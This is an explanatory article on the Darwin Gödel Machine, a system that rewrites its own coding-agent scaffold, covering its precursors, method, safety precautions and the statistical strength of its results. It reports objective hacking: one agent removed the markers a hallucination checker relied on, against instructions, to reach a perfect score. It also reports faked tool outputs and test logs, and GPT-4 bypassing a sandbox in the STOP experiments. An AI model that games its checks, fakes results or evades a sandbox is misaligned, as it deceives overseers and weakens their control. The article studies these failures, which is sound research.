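# The Darwin Gödel Machine and its claims about self-improvement

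## 2003 to early 2025: from provable self-improvement to agents that design agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a software system that repeatedly rewrites its own program, tests each new version on programming tasks, and keeps those that still work so it can rewrite them further. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that 80 rounds of rewriting raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on one benchmark of software tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. The name combines the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, with Darwinian evolution, in which changes occur without such proof and persist if they survive selection.

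A foundation model is a large pretrained model, here always a language model such as GPT-4 or Claude. By itself it only turns text into more text. A coding agent is a program that lets such a model read, write and run code to complete a software task. The code around the model (its prompts, tools and workflow) is called the scaffold. The DGM rewrites the scaffold but doesn't change the model's weights, so any improvement comes from making better use of the same model.

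In both benchmarks, an agent must change a code repository to meet a written request, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. SWE-bench Verified, which Zhang and colleagues call SWE-bench, draws its tasks from real GitHub issues in Python projects. People filtered the set so that every task is solvable. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Python, and most of them require writing a solution in a single file. Its developer uses it mainly to test Aider, another coding agent. Polyglot is less well known than SWE-bench, and Zhang and colleagues think it is less likely to be in the models' training data.

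### Changing only what one can prove

The idea of a machine that improves itself goes back at least to the 1960s. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave it a rigorous form. Picture a computer with a single life of *T* time steps, acting in an environment that sends it rewards. Its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then on:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ Σ *r*(τ) | *s*, *Env* ], with τ running from the present step to *T*,

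where *s* is the state of the machine, its own code included, and *Env* is the state of the environment.

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the environment and may be quite bad at it. The other is a proof searcher, which works from axioms describing the hardware, the rewards and costs, the utility function, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. The axioms can include that code because a program can contain a complete description of itself, just as some programs can print their own text.

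The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. Most pairs lead nowhere. The machine hands control to a candidate only when the proof ends in a statement of one particular form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

*u*(switch to the candidate at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*).

The right-hand side, the value of not switching, already includes the value of every alternative the machine might find later, because a machine that doesn't switch goes on searching. A proof that switching is worth more therefore takes those alternatives into account. This gives Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem: if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for another. The machine may even replace its proof searcher or its utility function, but only if it can first prove that the replacement is better by the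 standard of the *old* utility function, taking all later self-changes into account.

In the theorem, "globally optimal" means only that switching to the new program is better than waiting, given a particular set of axioms and a particular initial searcher. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever reach the best possible program, or even a better one. The theorem holds even for a Gödel machine that never finds a useful proof and so never changes. Schmidhuber acknowledges these limits. Some good rewrites are unprovable in principle, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unproved (Gödel's result, and the source of the machine's name). Many more would need proofs too long for the machine's time and memory.

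How much this matters depends on the kind of improvement. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines with almost no downside, so the net benefit is clear without calculating exact utilities. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that acquires a new tool for searching code or running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, even though it seems useful, and a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need premises from which the behaviour of a large neural network follows, and nobody has a usable set, a gap that better theorem provers alone would not fill.

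An alternative to proving that a change will help is to try it and measure the result. Schmidhuber had done this in the 1990s, with learners that modified themselves and periodically undid any modification that had not increased the rate of reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, since measurement only assesses changes already made and need not favour the provably best ones. The DGM also relies on measurement, which gives a weaker guarantee but can be run in practice. The Gödel machine's target theorem covers everything that follows from a rewrite, including all later rewrites, whereas a test score covers only the tasks in the test. An agent with a higher score has become better at those coding tasks. Whether it has also become better at improving itself, and whether such improvement can accelerate, are separate questions.

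### AI-generating algorithms and stepping stones

The "Darwin" in the name comes from a different line of research. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) contrasted two routes to general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as humans). Clune was then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, and later became one of the DGM's senior authors. On the manual path, researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one by one and trust that someone will eventually work out how to combine dozens or hundreds of them. Clune thought most of the field was following this path without saying so. The other path is to build an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, that learns as much of this as possible by itself. This approach has three "pillars": learning the architectures of neural networks, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments and data on which the networks train. Clune considered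 the third the hardest and least studied.

Clune's case for AI-GAs is largely historical. Computer vision researchers spent years designing features by hand, and from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook those designs. Clune expected learned components to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning itself. He also pointed out that the approach has worked once already, because evolution, an unintelligent algorithm, produced human minds. But evolution used a planet's worth of computation, and Clune granted that the manual path might win because it needs less. He still thought AI-GAs more likely to win, with "high uncertainty". The systems that grew out of this programme are hybrids by his standard, because people designed and trained the foundation models and chose the test tasks, while the algorithm redesigns the scaffold.

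Clune also argued that his preferred path was the more dangerous one. An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that produces something more intelligent than its makers. He thought the last step could come suddenly, when somebody combined the right components with enough computation, and that the first person to do it might not know until afterwards. The resulting system's values would be harder to control than those of a machine built piece by piece. The quickest method might also be dangerous, because agents that evolve through ruthless competition could become deceptive or violent if those traits helped them win. He published anyway because he thought people would probably take this path regardless and society should know about it. He also called for safety research aimed specifically at AI-GAs.

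The argument in Clune's paper that matters most for the DGM's design comes from research on open-endedness, the study of processes that keep producing new things. Clune argues that rewarding progress towards a very ambitious goal is often a poor way of reaching it. In an example he borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, nobody could breed bacteria into intelligent beings by selecting those that did best on IQ tests, because every candidate would score zero for most of the process. Measured progress is also often misleading. Someone who had funded only devices that heated food faster and faster would not have arrived at the microwave oven, which came out of radar technology. The stepping stones to a breakthrough tend not to look like the breakthrough, so a search that keeps only the current best will discard them.

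Experiments support this, though most of them used small simulated worlds. Lehman and Stanley found that a search that rewarded only new behaviour and ignored the goal could solve problems that a goal-driven search failed to solve. Clune and others then built algorithms that keep the best solution of each of many kinds, and let a solution evolved for one niche take over another if it does better there. One of these, POET, generates obstacle courses along with the simulated robots that run them. Robots trained on one course often replaced robots that were stuck on another, and performance then rose well beyond where it had stalled.

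Clune adds, however, that aiming straight at a skill may work well when the learner is already fairly close to it. A coding agent that solves a fifth of its benchmark already has some of the skill it needs, so it is not obvious in advance that keeping weaker agents will help. Only a comparison with a system that discards them can show whether it does.

### Agents that design agents

By 2024, foundation models wrote code well enough to do some of the work of designing agents. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) proposed searching the space of programs for better agents, whereas earlier methods had mostly tuned prompts and left the rest of the agent unchanged. A general-purpose programming language can in principle express any agent, and foundation models are proficient in code.

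Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, uses a meta agent, meaning an agent whose job is to design other agents. It runs as follows:

1. The archive starts with a handful of standard designs made by people, for example one that tells the model to reason step by step before answering.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an interestingly new design, writes it as code, and twice reviews its own draft to check that the idea is novel.
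3. The new agent attempts a set of validation problems. If its code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five chances to repair it.
4. The agent goes into the archive along with its score, whether good or bad, and the loop returns to step 2.

GPT-4 was the meta agent, and the agents it designed ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. After 30 iterations on each subject, the best discovered agent scored 79.4 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test marked out of 100, compared with 65.8 for the best human design. On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 53.4%. The gain on graduate-level science questions was only about three percentage points, within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer them. If so, a scaffold can help a model make fewer mistakes on tasks it already knows how to do, but it cannot supply facts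 the model never learned. The same limit would apply to every system that leaves its model fixed.

The search also seemed to use earlier ideas as stepping stones. On a set of visual puzzles, the winning agent's elaborate feedback mechanism drew on ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which had brought a high score when it first appeared. This interpretation comes from looking back at one search, and it does not show how a search that dropped its weak designs would have done.

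ADAS does not improve itself. The agents it discovers answer questions about texts and sums, but they do not design agents. The meta agent has a longer archive to read by the last iteration, but it is still the same program with the same abilities. Hu and colleagues recognized this and listed "higher-order ADAS", in which the meta agent would itself be redesigned, as future work.

### The nearest relatives

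Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had already tried to close that loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They began with an "improver", a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the best one. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved solutions to other problems. The scores rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so self-application can also compound mistakes. Zelikman and colleagues did not call the result full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself never changed, and they warned that an improver that does better on other tasks may not be better at improving itself. In about 0.4% of 10,000 attempted improvements, GPT-4 switched off a sandbox flag or otherwise bypassed the sandbox.

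In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*

"Gödel Agent" (2024) let an agent edit its own code while that code was running, including the part that does the editing. The agent makes a change, checks its score and continues, without the proofs its name suggests. With GPT-3.5, it beat Meta Agent Search on MGSM by 64.2% to 53.4% and roughly tied with it on three other tests. In 14 of 100 trials it ended up worse than it began, and in 4 it stopped unexpectedly, typically because it had broken the code it used to modify itself. An unrestricted version scored far higher, mainly because it asked stronger models such as GPT-4o for help, which is not what most people mean by self-improvement.

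Neither system worked on the kind of task involved in self-modification, and getting better at arithmetic puzzles does not obviously make an agent better at editing a large program. A month before the DGM appeared, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (SICA; Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) addressed this with a coding agent that edits its own full codebase. Because this editing is itself a coding job, an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at modifying itself, and the DGM rests on the same assumption. SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000. The exact size of the gain deserves some caution, because scores were uneven (27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14) and the same 50 tasks were also used to help choose which agent to build on.

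SICA also keeps an archive of past agents, but only the best one so far makes the next edit. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the main difference from their own system, in which any agent in the archive can become a parent (the agent selected for modification), so a design with a poor score may still have descendants.

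## May 2025: how the system rewrites its own code, and its safety precautions

A run of the DGM starts from a single, simple coding agent, which consists of a foundation model with a short prompt and two tools. The prompt gives the location of a code repository, the problem to solve and how to run the repository's tests. One tool runs commands in Bash, the standard Linux command line. The other views and edits only whole files, so the model has to rewrite an entire file to change one line with it. The model chooses which tool to use at each step.

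Zhang and colleagues had this agent and its descendants rewrite themselves. Each iteration makes one new agent, the child, which joins the archive if it works. In outline:

```
archive = { starting agent, with its score }
repeat 80 times:
    parent = an agent drawn from the archive by weight
    issue  = o1's proposal, based on a task the parent failed
    child  = a copy of the parent, edited by the parent to resolve the issue
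    score  = the child's result on the benchmark
    if the child runs and can still edit code:
        add the child and its score to the archive
```

### Choosing a parent

Every agent in the archive has a weight, which depends on α, the share of benchmark tasks it solves, and *n*, the number of its children that work:

*w* = σ(10 × (α − 0.5)) × 1/(1 + *n*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.5 to an agent that solves half its tasks and about 0.05 to one that solves a fifth of them. The second factor starts at 1 and falls to a half after the first working child, a third after the second, and so on. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With three agents in the archive, the figures might look like this:

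| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.008 | 1% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.134 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 78% |

Suppose the best agent then has three working children. Its weight drops to 0.125, and its chance of being the next parent becomes about 47%, slightly lower than the second-best agent's chance of about 50%. The third agent's chance is about 3%.

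Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being drawn, however small. Broken children do not count towards *n*, so an agent loses no weight when its rewrites fail. The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a "novelty bonus", rewards having few children. The formula does not check whether an agent's design differs from the others, so an archive could in principle fill up with near-copies of one idea. Open-ended exploration, the search for stepping stones, depends here on keeping weak agents in the draw and on how varied the proposed changes are.

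### From a failed task to a new agent

Once the system has a parent, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, chooses what to change. Zhang and colleagues picked o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them. Its input includes the parent's code, the log of a benchmark task the parent failed, the patch (set of code changes) the parent submitted, the test results, and the benchmark's hidden tests, which the parent is not given.

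From this material, o1 summarizes what went wrong, lists possible improvements, chooses one and writes it up as a GitHub-style issue that a software engineer could work from. Zhang and colleagues put a fair amount of their own experience into o1's instructions. The improvement has to help with any repository, not only the one in the log. The agent already picks suitable tools itself, so o1 should not propose a workflow that forces it to use a particular one. Zhang and colleagues also rule out a common kind of endless loop that can leave an agent stuck.

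The parent then receives the issue as if it were a benchmark task, except that the repository is its own code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) powers this step for both benchmarks. It also powers the agents when they attempt SWE-bench, but on Polyglot they run on OpenAI's o3-mini, which allowed faster iterations and avoided Claude's rate limits. A Polyglot score therefore measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini, although Claude does the rewriting.

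The child first attempts ten tasks, which test whether it can still edit a codebase. In the SWE-bench run, about half of the children could, and the system discarded the rest. A child that passes attempts more tasks for a fuller score and enters the archive regardless of the result. Unlike the Gödel machine, the system doesn't require proof that a rewrite is an improvement, so an agent that performs worse than its parent can stay in the archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents.

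### What the agents changed

One of the most productive changes in the SWE-bench run created the agent that Zhang and colleagues label node 24. The change replaced a command that overwrote the whole file with one that finds a given piece of text in the file and substitutes another. If the text to be replaced is missing or occurs more than once, the command returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. The model no longer has to reproduce hundreds of unchanged lines to fix one, so it has fewer chances to damage them by accident. Node 24 scored 40.5%, and many later agents built on it.

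Another agent, node 6, came from a similar attempt. It kept the old command and added options for editing by line or by token (a small unit of text), each with its own list of actions, but scored only 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues take the two agents as evidence that implementations of the same idea can perform very differently, which they see as a reason to let the search try an idea more than once. However, node 24 had also inherited other improvements from its ancestors, so the editor may not account for the whole difference in scores.

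Six modifications lead from the starting agent to the best one on SWE-bench:

1. The agent checks its patch and tries again if the patch is empty or changes only test files.
2. The file viewer can show a chosen range of lines.
3. Exact string replacement takes the place of whole-file overwriting (node 24).
4. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarizes the older part and continues.
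5. The agent produces up to three candidate patches, runs tests on each, and has a model choose among them.
6. Each new attempt comes with a record of the earlier patches and their test results, and the model's choice now serves only to break ties.

The Polyglot run separately produced several of the same features. Its best agent can view files by line, replace strings, and use earlier test results to guide new attempts. It also has an undo command.

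Some of these discoveries put existing parts to use. The starting agent could already display a range of lines through Bash, and the description of its Bash tool includes an example. The starting code also contained a function for choosing among candidate patches and others for running regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The agent's main routine did not call any of these functions until the fifth modification. Using existing parts this way is still useful engineering, and no person told the system to do it, but it is a smaller step than inventing the method.

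### What the system cannot change

A modification can change only the agent's own code. The weights of the models, o1's diagnosis prompt, the formula for choosing parents, the rules of the archive and the procedure for evaluating agents all stay the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues accept that a fixed search procedure may limit any acceleration. They kept it fixed because evolving it too might take exponentially more computation to reach the same gains. They also imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new foundation models, but this also required too much computation to try.

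Of these fixed parts, the diagnosis prompt matters most for the claim that the agents get better at improving themselves. Modifying an agent well requires finding a worthwhile change and then implementing it. A better coding agent should be better at implementing changes, but o1 chooses them, using the same instructions however good the parent has become. Any gain in the ability to self-improve therefore has to come mostly from better implementation. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable, although parent selection stayed fixed in its main experiments.

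### Risks and precautions

When a program rewrites itself to score well on a benchmark, a change that raises the score could also introduce a security hole or unwanted behaviour. If the benchmark doesn't measure such flaws, nothing in the loop removes them, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify them over successive generations. They also worry that repeated rewriting could make the code too complicated for people to understand well enough to oversee.

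The safety precautions were fairly conventional. The agents ran and rewrote themselves inside sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can do to the machine hosting it, and every execution had a strict time limit. The agents modified only their own Python code, and only to do better on coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues monitored scores and code changes, and the archive records which agent came from which and what changed. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a blog post by Sakana AI, where three of the paper's five authors worked, the runs also took place under human supervision and with strict limits on web access. The supervision consisted of monitoring, and the system evaluated each modification automatically without needing human approval first.

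Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. They are confident that the work "was never unsafe", but add that scaled-up versions could be. Their confidence rests on the sandboxes and the models' limited abilities at the time, so it does not apply to a DGM built on much stronger models. In their code release, they tell users that overtly malicious actions are highly unlikely but that model-written code "may still behave destructively" because of the model's lack of ability or alignment.

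Zhang and colleagues also see a possible safety benefit in the loop, which improves whatever the evaluation measures. If the evaluation covered safety or transparency, the agents might discover better safeguards or make their own workings easier to follow. Developers could also write principles of conduct into the first agent, but an agent that can edit its own code can delete them, so it would need some incentive to keep them. The researchers suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that evaluates the rest of the system and can halt it.

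### The tool-hallucination run

As a first test of this idea, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to try to fix a fault in its own agents. When the conversation became very long, Claude sometimes stopped calling tools and instead wrote a tool call and its supposed result as ordinary text. In one case it produced a detailed record of six tests passing in 0.001 seconds and added that such speed was to be expected, though no test had run. The model then reads such text as part of its input, and Sakana AI describes the agent continuing as if its code had passed.

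The run lasted 150 iterations. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, on the reasoning that an agent that hallucinated in one would probably do so in others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log free of hallucinated tool use and, if the log was clean, up to one more for using tools in all its calls to Claude. The second point matters because an agent could avoid fake tool calls by hardly using tools at all. The final score, out of 2.0, was the average over the three tasks.

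To detect hallucinations, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code attach special markers to the record of every real tool call. A model that imitates a tool call in plain text tends to copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text shows that the call was fake.

Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. The agents in its lineage had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried various remedies, such as deleting a supposed tool result from the text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, reached without gaming the score. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had changed the logging so that real tool calls no longer produced the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction not to change those markers.

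This is objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and they found that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see them. Hiding the functions evidently did not prevent hacking, and it also makes it hard to say whether node 114's change was an attempt to cheat. The edit looks like an ordinary cleanup of the log format, and the agent wrote it without seeing the checker. But the search favours high scores however they are achieved, and the score included no penalty for disobeying the instruction about the markers.

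Sakana AI describes both the faked test logs and the removal of the markers as reward hacking, but only removing the markers raised the score that guided the search. A faked log can't raise a SWE-bench score, because the benchmark runs its own tests on the code the agent submits. If anything, it lowers the score, since the agent may submit code it never tested. Sakana AI says the traceable lineage made the marker removal easy to catch, but acknowledges that preventing such hacks needs more work. The appearance of a perfect score after two modifications presumably helped too. A hack that added a few percentage points somewhere in a long series of edits would be much easier to miss.

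Part of the system for measuring hallucinations was inside the code that the agents could edit. The SWE-bench tests lie outside that code. The hallucination checker did too, but it relied on markers that the agent itself produced, so a rewrite could remove the markers without stopping the hallucinations. Recording tool calls somewhere the agents could not edit would have prevented this. It would not have caught an agent whose model made up tool results in another format, without the markers, and the score would have counted that agent as free of hallucinations. Requiring a proof, as a Gödel machine does, would have blocked the change only if the utility function had described the real aim of stopping the hallucinations. If the machine's reward were the checker's output, removing the markers could pass its test too.

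## The coding results and how far they support the claims

The DGM had two main runs of 80 iterations each. In one, agents attempted SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and in the other, Polyglot tasks with o3-mini. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks, so Zhang and colleagues tested in stages. SWE-bench agents that passed the ten-task check attempted 50 more tasks, and the promising ones went on to another 140, for a total of 200. Even so, the SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

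The DGM's best SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues compared it with OpenHands, a human-designed agent that was then the best open-source one whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks using the same Claude model. The DGM therefore roughly matched the best open-source design, though closed-source agents still did better. If the first and last agents both attempted all 200 tasks, the 30-point rise is more than six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

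On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The final agent clearly beat Aider, but Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt per task, which may suit Aider less well. They consider a single attempt closer to real use, whereas the public Polyglot leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again.

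### Choosing and scoring agents on the same tasks

The starting agent did equally well on the 50 search tasks and on the full Polyglot benchmark, so the search tasks were not unusually easy for it. The final agent did seven points worse on the full benchmark than on the search tasks. Its gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, so about a third of the improvement did not carry over. Even the lower figure slightly overstates the gain on other tasks, because the full benchmark of 225 tasks includes the 50 search tasks. If the final agent solved the same number of those as before, it solved about 29% of the rest, still twice the starting agent's rate.

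A drop like this is to be expected when the same tasks are used both to choose an agent and to score it. A measured score depends on both skill and luck, and the highest-scoring agent in a large archive has probably been luckier than most. With only 50 tasks, one extra success adds two points. The search can also produce changes that do help, but mainly on the kinds of task in the failure logs given to o1. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these two effects.

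The SWE-bench result has no comparable check, since the 200 tasks behind the final score were also used to help select the agent. If the gain shrank by the same proportion as on Polyglot, about 20 of the 30 points would remain. The real loss is probably smaller, because chance affects a score on 200 tasks less than a score on 50.

Other automated searches for scaffolds have had the same problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ADAS and another search method, ShinkaEvolve, on questions from a mathematics competition. The scaffolds that scored best on the 2024 questions did more than 10% worse on the 2025 questions. A majority vote over several answers dropped only about 5%, and it beat every scaffold the searches had picked this way. The scaffolds' scores on the 2024 questions also fell when Gideoni and colleagues tested them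 ten times instead of three, so part of the apparent gain had been luck.

A cleaner design keeps some tasks out of the search. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) used 64 Polyglot tasks to choose among self-modified agents and 145 others to score the winner. They ran each search method twelve times and gave every method the same number of test evaluations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best method raised the held-out score from 57.4% to 65.2%. This shows that a search of this kind can produce gains on tasks it never used, but it is not a replication of the DGM, because the scaffold was much simpler and the starting score much higher.

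### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran three:

- With a **fixed meta agent**, the starting agent makes every modification, whichever agent the system draws as the parent. This imitates ADAS.
- With **always the best parent**, only the highest-scoring agent so far can be modified, as in SICA.
- With **no archive**, each new working agent replaces the previous one, even if it is worse.

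The best scores, in per cent, were:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Fixed meta agent | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always the best parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The first version of the paper, in May 2025, had only two baselines, the fixed meta agent and the version with no archive. Zhang and colleagues later added the best-parent version, the cost of the baselines, repeated runs on Polyglot, the share of new agents that work, and tests of each final agent on the other benchmark. Several of these additions address obvious objections to the original experiments.

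The version with no archive barely improved, because it can't go back to an earlier agent after a bad modification, which then harms every later agent. A version that always builds on the best agent avoids that problem, and it recovered 16.7 of the 27 points that separate the no-archive version from the full DGM on SWE-bench. The other 10.3 points are the best estimate of what the search gained by building on weaker agents too, and Clune's argument about stepping stones applies only to this part of the gain.

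The fixed meta agent matters more for the claim of self-improvement. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full system's 30, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Roughly three-fifths of the progress could therefore be achieved with o1's proposals, an archive to draw on, and a rewriting agent that never changed. Zhang and colleagues call self-improvement essential for *continual* progress, and point out that the fixed meta agent's gains came early and then tapered off. They may be right, but their claim concerns only the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench.

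### How certain is an 11-point difference?

Suppose each of the two best agents attempted 200 SWE-bench tasks. This is a reasonable assumption, since 39.0% is exactly 78 out of 200 and no whole number of tasks out of 60 gives that figure. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.39 × 0.61/200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 11-point difference then runs from about 1 to 21 points. With 60 tasks each, the standard error would be 9 points and the interval would include zero. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably narrow the interval. Anyone can try one, because Zhang and colleagues have released the models' output logs from their experiments.

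An agent's score also varies when it repeats the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The gap would be wider on 200 tasks, but 11 points is still more than this kind of noise would usually produce.

These calculations compare two finished agents, so they leave out the larger uncertainty of whether a second search would have found agents as good. A useful editing tool that appears early in one run may never appear in another. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs on SWE-bench, where each run costs $22,000. But they ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and take this as evidence that the results are reproducible.

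The repeats help because all three runs must have scored well above the fixed meta agent's 28.0%, so the published 38.0% was not a lucky outlier. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation (assuming a normal distribution, its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 14 points), and each ablation was still run only once. In the twelve-run experiments of Darzi and colleagues, the final agents' held-out Polyglot scores had standard deviations of about 3 to 4.5 points between runs of the same method. If DGM searches have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly 6, and a gap of 10 or 11 points would be fairly unusual but not extraordinary. The full system came first on both benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

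### Transfer to other models and tasks

If the DGM had only found tricks that suited one model on one set of tasks, its agents should do poorly with other models or tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the model inside the finished scaffold, and later by testing each final agent on the other benchmark.

| Final agent from | Tested on | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
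| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent transfers very well. Its gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, is larger than its gain with the original model. On Polyglot, it comes within two points of the agent evolved on that benchmark. This is strong evidence that the SWE-bench run produced generally useful engineering improvements.

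Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor inside the starting scaffold. The scaffold probably limited its performance, for instance by making it rewrite whole files. Removing such an obstacle is a real improvement, but a search has easier gains available when it starts from a poor scaffold.

The Polyglot agent transfers much less well. Its 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench amounts to nine tasks out of 200, about what chance could produce. With either Claude model it gains only about one point on Polyglot itself, so its improvements seem to have suited o3-mini in particular. Switching the starting agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) raises its Polyglot score to 32.0%, slightly more than the final agent scores with o3-mini after 80 iterations of rewriting the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues read the model transfers as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but the SWE-bench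 agent's results support this much better than the Polyglot agent's.

They also ran a version of the DGM only on Polyglot's Python tasks and then tested its best agent on the other languages. That agent did about as well on them as the agent from the run on all languages, and much better than the starting agent. The improvements therefore do not depend on one programming language, even if many depend on the model.

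### From better coding to better self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues' case for self-improvement depends on their stated assumption that a better coding agent is also better at modifying itself. If so, the benchmark measures both abilities, and selecting for one also selects for the other.

This is plausible for the part of the job that the agent does. It is less plausible as a general rule, because tests can check whether a benchmark task was solved correctly, but a good self-modification has to help later agents on tasks nobody has chosen yet. An agent can also improve on the benchmark in ways that don't help its descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) later reported a mismatch between agents' coding scores and their potential for further improvement.

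The most direct evidence in the 2025 experiments is the share of new agents that could still edit code. In the full SWE-bench run, 41 of 80 attempts produced such an agent (51.3%), compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) with the fixed meta agent. The difference is about two and a half standard errors if the attempts are independent. The share was also 32.5% in the version with no archive, where agents did modify themselves but hardly got better at coding. This fits the idea that agents that are better at coding break their successors less often.

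However, a child can work without being better than its parent, so an agent that made smaller, safer edits would have more working children without being any better at finding improvements. The fixed meta agent is also handicapped because it can only overwrite whole files, and the code it has to edit grows as its descendants add features. A single better editing tool might account for much of the difference. That would still be self-improvement, because an agent built the tool and its descendants used it to modify themselves, but it could be a one-time gain rather than a continuing process.

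The ablation runs a whole search with each kind of modifier, so early luck affects which parents and proposals come later. A cleaner test would give the starting agent and the final agent the same parents and the same proposals from o1, let each make many modifications, and compare how good the resulting children are.

The comparison is also unequal because each of the two original baselines cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full DGM. Zhang and colleagues answer that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stagnates. That is a reasonable argument, and part of the extra cost comes from the DGM's success. Broken children drop out after ten tasks, while working ones go on to 60, so the DGM's 15 additional working children would alone explain more than $4,000 of the difference. But it is still disputed whether the fixed meta agent has really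 stagnated at 39.0%, and spending another $12,000 on it would have been a good test.

The amount of computation each agent uses per task raises a similar question. The best SWE-bench agent can write three patches, test them and choose one, while the starting agent writes only one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, though they note that some expensive agents do worse than cheaper ones. Retrying can help a lot. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts. An agent can get the full gain only if it always recognizes the successful patch. Still, a starting agent with three attempts and a simple way of choosing among them would have been an informative baseline.

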